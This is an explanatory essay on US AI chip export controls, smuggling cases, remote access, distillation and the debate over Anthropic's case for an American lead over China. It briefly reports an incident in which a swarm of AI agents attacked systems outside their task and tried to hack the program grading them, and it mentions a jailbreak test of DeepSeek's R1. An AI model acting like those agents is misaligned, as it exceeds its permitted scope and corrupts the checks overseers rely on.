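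The $2.5 billion figure is the value of the servers bought in 2024 and 2025. Converge Digest adds that prosecutors say about $510 million worth of American-assembled systems went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. If they are right, one of the largest known diversions of AI chips was under way while Nvidia was mocking Anthropic's claim that chips had been smuggled with live lobsters. At the price Anthropic gives for an H100, $510 million would buy nearly 22,000 of them. The actual number of chips must be lower, because servers contain other parts and newer chips cost more.

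Freifeld (2026) reported in *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* that Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. Liaw resigned his posts the day after his arrest and has pleaded not guilty. Chang was still a fugitive in March. Prosecutors have not accused Supermicro itself. Sun's plea makes it hard to doubt that there was a scheme, but no jury has yet weighed the evidence on who led it or how large it was.

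Smaller American cases also provide evidence of smuggling. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty in a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. Prosecutors have also charged three people with trying to buy millions of dollars' worth of AI chips from a California company and ship them to China through Thailand, according to the Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged*. Those charges concern chips the defendants allegedly tried to buy, so the case is weak evidence of how many reached China.

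The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the US has been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company and Nvidia customer, diverted chips. Nvidia asked for Megaspeed's sales records in 2025 and put the company on a "no sell" list. Singapore's police have found no offence so far, but AsiaOne's *Alice Huang, tied to Nvidia CEO, was barred from re-entering Singapore* (2026) reports that they are still investigating the company and six people. Those investigated include Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former managing director. Her reported affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, led to the scandal over Nvidia's compliance.

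### How many chips get through

Court cases cover only the smugglers who were caught. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, the think tank whose forecast of training costs Anthropic had used, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the researchers had to rely on press reports and other indirect evidence.

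At $23,500 a chip, the median comes to about $3.3 billion for the year, the same order of magnitude as the purchases in the Supermicro indictment. Anthropic's comment cites a report that Nvidia legally shipped about a million H20s to China in 2024, for $12 billion. At the median, smugglers would have added one chip for every seven of those, though the smuggled chips were generally much better for training.

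This fits Amodei's argument fairly well. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but hardly $100 billion, and the estimate is much closer to $1 billion. The estimated number of chips is also nearly three times the 50,000 that DeepSeek reportedly owned. Smuggling on that scale could keep a few Chinese labs close to the frontier, but it could not supply the millions of chips that Amodei expected powerful AI to need.

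### Renting chips in South-East Asia

Remote access has been easier than smuggling for a Chinese lab that wants a very large cluster. The lab sends its training data and code to a foreign data centre and downloads the finished model, without having to forge documents or bribe customs officers. It also gets to use the newest hardware, with the manufacturer's support.

In a November 2025 report on Alibaba and ByteDance, the Financial Times said that such training had increased after Washington restricted the H20 that April. The H20 ban, which Anthropic had asked for, thus seems to have pushed some Chinese demand towards better chips abroad. That is a reason to regulate rental as well as sales, as Anthropic came to argue, but it also means that each restriction is much less effective without the other.

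Remote access was mostly legal until the licence rule of November 2026, so it is a different kind of problem from the Supermicro case. Better policing would not have stopped it, and neither would location tracking, because a tracker would show the chips where their owner said they were. Remote access and smuggling can still be hard to tell apart. A cloud company with Chinese customers has a legitimate reason to buy thousands of chips, so investigators have to check that the chips stayed in the building.

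### Distillation

To distill a stronger model, a lab sends it a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The only controlled chips this requires are the ones the stronger model's owner already provides access to. American labs distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation saves compute because most attempts in reinforcement learning fail, and a lab copying the finished model can collect good answers without running the failed attempts.

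Anthropic forbids customers to use Claude's outputs for distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese lab, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might also reach, so individual accounts would have been hard to spot. US agencies issued an advisory on distillation in September 2026. China's Commerce Ministry has denied the accusations.

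Anthropic's evidence comes from its own account records, which outsiders cannot inspect. Anthropic is in a good position to know how much text was taken through the accounts, but not how much that text improved the Chinese models. A lab still needs a capable base model to train on that text, and its own chips to train the model and serve its users. Distillation can narrow the capability lead, but a lab that uses it still faces the compute shortage that Chinese executives complain about.

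### Nvidia's case and the money on both sides

Nvidia has moved from denying that its AI chips are smuggled towards arguing that smuggled chips are a bad investment. In May 2025 Jensen Huang said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips, although Singapore had already charged three men and the US was already investigating Megaspeed. In July the Financial Times reported that at least $1 billion of Nvidia's restricted chips had reached China in three months. Nvidia replied that building data centres from smuggled parts was a losing proposition, because it services and supports only authorised products. That is a fair point about cost and reliability, but buyers who spend hundreds of millions of dollars on such servers evidently think they can manage.

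Nvidia objects to "kill switches" and back doors, hidden controls that would let someone disable a chip or get into it remotely. It argues that hackers would find them and that foreign customers would stop trusting American hardware. Checking a chip's location is a milder measure, and Nvidia has developed optional software for it. Newsroom America reported that the company privately told a lawmaker that tracking was feasible, while an industry group was expressing doubts. Nvidia therefore objects mainly to making such features compulsory.

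Huang's disagreement with Amodei goes beyond smuggling. In Paris in June 2025, he said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says. He also said Amodei thinks AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, which Amodei called an outrageous lie. Huang argues that if Nvidia leaves a market, Huawei will take it. He told a House committee in spring 2025 that the AI Diffusion Rule would force Nvidia to retreat from the rest of the world as it was already retreating from China.

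Nvidia has a lot of money at stake in chip export controls. It took a $4.5 billion charge when the April 2025 licence requirement left it with H20 chips it could not sell. Nvidia also gets paid for chips that are diverted, so its reasons to stop smuggling are legal and reputational. Those reasons have grown stronger with the Megaspeed affair.

Anthropic gains if its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, particularly since several of them give capable models away. But it also has financial ties to Nvidia. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, which committed to using large amounts of computing power from Nvidia's systems. Nvidia thus has a stake in the success of a company that relies partly on its chips while lobbying Washington to restrict its sales. Amodei kept speaking out after the deal and made his North Korea comparison two months later.

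## Whether a US lead helps or harms cooperation with China

Amodei wants the US to deny China the chips it most needs, but also wants China to cooperate on making AI safe. Whether the US can have both depends largely on how American labs and Beijing would react to a long American lead. Anthropic expects such a lead to make the labs more careful and Beijing more willing to bargain. Critics expect Beijing to speed up its AI work, refuse to talk or act aggressively.

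### Anthropic's case for a lead

In February 2025, Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, asked Amodei how he had come to support export controls when he and others in AI safety had warned for years about the dangers of racing. Amodei answered that he still worried about a race, and most of all about one in which the two countries were evenly matched, because each would have economic and military reasons to keep going and neither could risk stopping to test its systems. Opponents of American safety laws say that China will jump ahead if the US slows down, and Amodei called that argument "absolutely correct".

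He saw two ways for the US to stay ahead of China. It could speed up its own work, which would leave less time for care, or slow China down, which would widen the gap without rushing anyone in America. In his example, a country two years ahead spends six months making its systems safe and still has a lead. He admitted the plan might be futile.

He didn't think the US could rely on an agreement with Beijing, because no authority can bind both countries the way one law can bind every American company. He still favoured trying, and imagined that treaties might make things 10% safer. He said a bigger improvement would require compelling evidence that AI threatened every country, which nobody had yet.

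In "2028", Anthropic added that talks with China on safety have the best prospects when the US has a large advantage, and that a commanding lead would give Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade. It expects a close race to lead labs to release models sooner with less testing, and governments to delay safety rules for fear of falling behind.

The paper's figures on careless labs all concern China. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results by 2025. CAISI found that a version of DeepSeek's R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. But these labs were behind American ones at the time, and the figures are equally consistent with labs neglecting safety in order to catch up. If that is right, a longer American lead could make Chinese labs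 less careful.

Anthropic's argument is about American labs, and their record is not encouraging either. They have been months ahead of China since 2023, and serious incidents have happened anyway. A lead gives them room to be careful, but they are also racing each other. Anthropic also hasn't always described the lead as a chance to slow down. In his Senate testimony, Chhabra recommended keeping "as large of a lead as possible", which, taken literally, would mean never slowing down.

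### From "slight moderation" to a slowdown

In his January 2026 essay "The Adolescence of Technology", Amodei called stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop. He ranked the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying actor that might use AI to seize power. He argued that nuclear weapons might not deter a country with powerful AI, because the AI could help it find submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. Even under a stable balance of power, he wrote, each autocracy could use AI to repress its own people.

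The essay allowed for "a slight moderation" of the pace. Democracies could deny autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years, then use the time gained to build AI more carefully. This repeats the ChinaTalk argument but gives no numbers.

By September, Amodei (2026) went much further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA*, read this as a change of course from January. Amodei gave two reasons. First, since about the summer, AI had been doing more of the work of building its successors, and progress had become drastically faster. Second, in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he feared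 that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the entire internet.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each lab lets independent evaluators work inside it, which Anthropic committed to do immediately. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where the law hinders them. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can, paying attention to how compliance can be verified. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported that, in the same essay, he asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and remote access.

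Amodei reconciles these requests by saying that any slowdown should be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian regimes, as quoted in Shultz (2026), *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*. If democracies slow down by more than that, Chinese projects that haven't slowed will pass them. On this view, each month that export controls add to the lead gives American labs another month to work on safety without needing China's consent.

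Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. Under his rule, gaining that time requires a lead of more than a year or two, but the US lead in mid-2026 was under a year. The remaining time would have to come from tighter controls, which are slow to take effect, or from an agreement with China. That makes the third step much more important to the plan than Amodei's cautious wording suggests.

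Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and again asked the US to coordinate with China while maintaining export controls. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replied for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead allows. He proposes that the US first pause AI research, to buy time and show Beijing that it is serious, and then negotiate. The US would resume development and try to slow China down only if the talks failed. The weakness of this order is that the pause uses up the lead during the talks, so Beijing could gain by stalling.

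### Jeffrey Ding's objections

The most detailed attack on "2028" is ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. Jeffrey Ding, who wrote it, is a political scientist at George Washington University who translates Chinese writing on AI. He compares Anthropic's confidence to religious dogma, but many of his objections are about facts.

Anthropic wrote that a regime could deploy a new AI capability "in weeks, not years". Ding has studied how more than ten general-purpose technologies spread, and says they all took far longer. Electricity took decades to change armed forces, mainly through communications, transport and logistics. He adds that Anthropic's source for "weeks" discusses weapons development in Ukraine, where he thinks people have exaggerated AI's role in drones. If he is right, a few months' lead in AI models matters much less for military power than Anthropic claims.

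Hacking is the best counterexample. With access to Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026, Mozilla fixed more security bugs in Firefox in a month than in all of 2025. Attackers with such a model could presumably have found many of those bugs just as quickly. Ding replies that the exercise also showed that many of Mozilla's systems were fairly well protected, and he doubts that AI will help attackers more than defenders. His history is probably a good guide to how armies and factories will adopt AI, but a poor guide to the use of AI to find software flaws.

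He also doubts that China would use AI better than the US if both had equally good systems. Chinese businesses adopt cloud computing at half the American rate, and he finds that China's armed forces lag well behind America's in sharing technology with civilian industry. He also points out that Amodei had moved his forecast for transformative AI from 2026 or 2027 to 2028. A reader commented on the post that Ding barely considers whether AI could speed up its own development. That omission looks more serious now if Amodei is right about what has happened since the summer.

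Ding is also not convinced that a large lead makes AI safer. He cites a mathematical model of AI races by Armstrong and colleagues, in which adding competitors increases the danger under some conditions and reduces it under others. But the result he quotes does not address Anthropic's claim, which is about how far apart the competitors are.

Ding's point about verification is stronger. Countries that agree to limit AI need a way to check on each other, and one idea is to have chips report how their owners use them. Ding argues that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if this method proves useful. The US could probably build such checks into American chips more easily than into Huawei's. But if China has fewer chips, inspectors have less to check. Ding accepts that the controls may be justified despite this drawback, but he wants Anthropic to acknowledge it.

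### What China would get from a deal

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He still thinks the US should threaten to use restrictions to throttle China's AI development, in order to get a deal in which both countries slow down.

Salib's proposal shows what is missing from Anthropic's claim about leverage. A threat works only if the other side can avoid it by agreeing, and Amodei has ruled out selling China chips, which is probably the concession it wants most. In January he wrote that he would oppose such sales even if powerful AI were much further away. One reason is that China could keep using the chips after breaking an agreement. As Amodei told Schneider, a country that has the chips can go on making model after model.

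In the same interview, Amodei said he was less worried about Chinese companies using American cloud services, because the provider can cut off access instantly, though he wanted to stop large-scale use eventually. Washington could offer access to rented chips as a concession and withdraw it later. China would keep any models it had already trained, so the offer would carry some risk. Amodei now wants Washington to restrict remote access, which leaves incentives such as lower tariffs or help with safety methods. He said he hoped DeepSeek would copy those methods.

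Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the US can't simply stop while China continues, but he fears that an overwhelming American lead could provoke something worse than a refusal, because Beijing might think it had little time left to act. He cites a March 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American AI effort before the lead became permanent. If he is right, the danger grows as the export controls succeed. In "2028", Anthropic predicts that such a lead would instead deter aggression. No country has yet had a lead of this kind in AI, so there is no direct evidence for either prediction.

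Bauschard also asks what the lead is in, since one country could have the best model while the other has more robots and factories. Anthropic does count adoption, worldwide distribution and political stability as parts of the competition. Its best reply is that China would also need chips to adopt AI widely, but a lead measured in months of model capability is only part of what matters.

### Beijing's replies and Amodei's language

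China's commerce ministry condemned the September essay within two days, and according to Stan, Beijing sees the plan as a Cold War script. The Foreign Ministry urged countries to work together on AI and warned against fear-mongering and confrontation, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China Pushes Back Against Anthropic CEO's Call to Curb Its AI* (2026). Both ministries represent a government that opposes the chip controls, so their objections are weak evidence that the controls are a mistake. China also gives up little by calling for cooperation while it is behind. Amodei said in 2025 that American officials had found little Chinese interest in earlier talks on AI safety, though he was not at those talks.

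A freelance policy adviser with no obvious stake in the chip trade made a similar complaint in a letter to The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026). The writer thinks it unrealistic to call China a "grave danger" and then expect it to negotiate. The letter cites a study which found that describing adversaries negatively makes the public more reluctant to cooperate with them against common threats, though the writer concedes that the study didn't look at political leaders. Beijing also agreed to a new AI channel with Washington 13 days after Amodei's essay appeared, so his language didn't prevent at least that step.

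Shultz objects to a different claim in the essay, that US companies are "carefully preventing" alignment risks that Chinese projects will run. An alignment risk is the danger that an AI system pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Shultz calls the claim about American companies untrue and says Amodei has no evidence that people in China are unconcerned. The first criticism is hard to answer because the incident that helped change Amodei's mind involved an American company's agents. On the second, Anthropic itself wrote in "2028" that growing numbers of Chinese researchers worry about AI safety, but that Chinese labs' practices have not caught up.

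### A gift to China, or to Anthropic

Other critics think Amodei is too soft. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with President Trump, who was playing down calls for regulation that week. Amodei would limit the slowdown to the size of the American lead, which answers this objection in principle, but nobody knows the lead precisely. If American labs slowed down by eight months when the true lead was four, Chinese labs would pass them. This risk is smaller if Chinese labs rely on copying American models as much as Anthropic says, because they would then also improve more slowly when American models do.

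Some critics object that Anthropic benefits commercially from its own advice. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that the company is winning the race it wants to slow. A limit on speed tends to benefit the leader. Anthropic is also preparing to sell shares to the public and describes a potential market of $30 trillion. Shultz adds that Amodei presents distillation, a commercial concern, as a security threat. Ding questions whether Anthropic is well placed to complain about copying, since it settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion.

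Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the plan, although Karpf thinks Anthropic is beating OpenAI. Their support suggests that pacing is more than a way for Anthropic to protect its position. It doesn't help justify the chip controls, because OpenAI and Musk's xAI also compete with Chinese labs. Anthropic's decision to stop serving Chinese-owned companies in 2025 is better evidence of its sincerity because it gave up customers, though those customers could also have used Claude to build competing models.

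Karpf is mainly concerned with who gets to decide, and would be even if Amodei were sincere. Amodei partly agrees. In January he included AI companies among those who might misuse AI to seize power, and in November he proposed legislation that would bind Anthropic along with its rivals.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reports that he and Trump agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that they agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xi said that AI must develop under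 human control. ChinaTechNews.com's *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) described the summit as short on breakthroughs.

Amodei welcomed the channel for incidents in a footnote to his November essay. The channel can help the two governments avoid misunderstandings, but it doesn't oblige either country to slow down. China agreed to it while the US was withholding its best chips, so export controls don't rule out all cooperation. The US lead was only months long at the time, so this much cooperation didn't require a large lead.

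Both inferences are weak because the summit covered much more than AI. The two countries also agreed on better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods in each direction, and the US had relaxed its policy on the H200 in January. The outcome is closest to Amodei's prediction to Schneider in 2025 that the two countries would reach limited agreements that were worth having but would not change much.

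A harder test began on 19 November, when the US restricted remote access less than two months after agreeing to the channel. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes a choice between a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement of the controls, but considers a middle path more likely. On that path, Beijing could not be sure that cooperating would get it chips or that refusing would cut them off, so the controls would be a poor bargaining tool.
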